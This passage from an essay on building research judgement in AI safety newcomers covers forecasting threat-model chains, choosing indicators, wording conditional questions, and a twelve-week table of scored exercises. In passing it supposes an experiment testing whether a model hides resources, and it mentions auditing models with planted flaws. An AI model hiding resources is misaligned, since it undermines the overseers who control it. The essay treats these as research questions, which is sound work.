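Suppose she gives the first step a 60% chance, the second 50% if the first happens, and the third 30% if the second happens. The chance of all three is then 9%. She can run the first experiment during her first few months. If the model hides resources, the chance of all three rises to 15%. If it doesn't, the chain fails as she wrote it, although she may reasonably decide that the model was too small to show the effect. She should say in advance how much a negative result would change her mind, since Tetlock's experts found many excuses after their forecasts failed.

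This gives her real feedback on the early steps but none on the last. Feedback on the early steps is also less informative about her skill at later ones. If skill at judging the first step correlates at 0.6 with skill at judging the third, and skill at the third correlates at 0.6 with skill at the last, then skill at the first may correlate with skill at the last at only 0.36. Both 0.6 figures are guesses, and nobody can measure the second yet.

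Choosing indicators is therefore a skill in itself. In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues proposed scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's views of which questions are most informative. This might help a newcomer avoid questions that every theory answers the same way, though again she could learn the group's blind spots. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that such methods might help only with planning one to five years ahead.

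She also has to word conditional questions carefully. Governments are likely to mandate masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still expect more deaths with a mandate than without one. Similarly, developers may monitor their models more closely when the models have been misbehaving, so more incidents at the developers who monitor most wouldn't mean that monitoring causes incidents. In 2021, Karger and colleagues addressed this problem by asking what would happen if someone introduced the policy immediately and left everything else unchanged.

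### A twelve-week illustration

These exercises could fit into an ordinary onboarding period alongside predictions of experimental results and a library of past cases. The plan below is an untested illustration.

| Family | Exercise | Scored judgements | Source of the answer | Level of taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real results | Predict two experimental results each working day | 120 | The experiments | Tactical |
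| Real results | Pick the better method in ten past comparisons a week, including unpublished ones | 120 | The original results | Project |
| Agreement with experts | Work through one ShadowBox scenario a week, each with four decisions | 48 | Two panels with opposing views | Project (32), threat-model (16) |
| Agreement with experts | Predict the mentor's answer to three questions a week | 36 | The mentor | Tactical and project |
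| Consistency | Rate 12 proposals in week 2 and again in week 9 | 24 | Her own other ratings | Project |
| Planted answers | Audit six models, two of them with nothing planted | 6 | The team that trained them | Tactical |
| Unresolved questions | Make two reciprocal forecasts a week for ten weeks | 20 | The other group | Threat-model |
| Unresolved questions | Forecast 30 near-term indicators that resolve by week 12 | 30 | Events | Early steps of threat models |

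This comes to 404 scored judgements, compared with perhaps one from a single project in the same period. If each audit takes a day, the exercises take about 100 hours, or a fifth of the newcomer's working time. Most of the rest should go to her own project, since none of the exercises teaches her to find a question nobody has asked.

Experiments, events or a planted flaw supply the answers to 276 of the judgements, but most of these concern tactical and project taste. Only 66 judgements bear on threat models, and 36 of those measure agreement with other people. Events can contradict only the other 30, which are the indicators. By the earlier formula, 30 independent yes-or-no questions would be enough to distinguish someone who is right about 72% of the time from a coin flip, but not someone who is right 60% of the time. The 120 past comparisons could distinguish someone who is right about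 61% of the time.

To show that it teaches judgement, a programme could publish newcomers' scores on unseen questions from before and after training. It would also need a comparison group. Suppose it randomly assigns 20 newcomers to the exercises and another 20 to spend the same hours on their projects, then has everyone judge 60 fresh comparisons afterwards. That gives 1,200 judgements in each group, which is just enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 65%. Differences between people would raise the number needed, so the programme might have to pool two or three cohorts.

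The comparisons in that final test should include some methods that looked good to experts and failed. Otherwise the trained group could win by learning what experts like.
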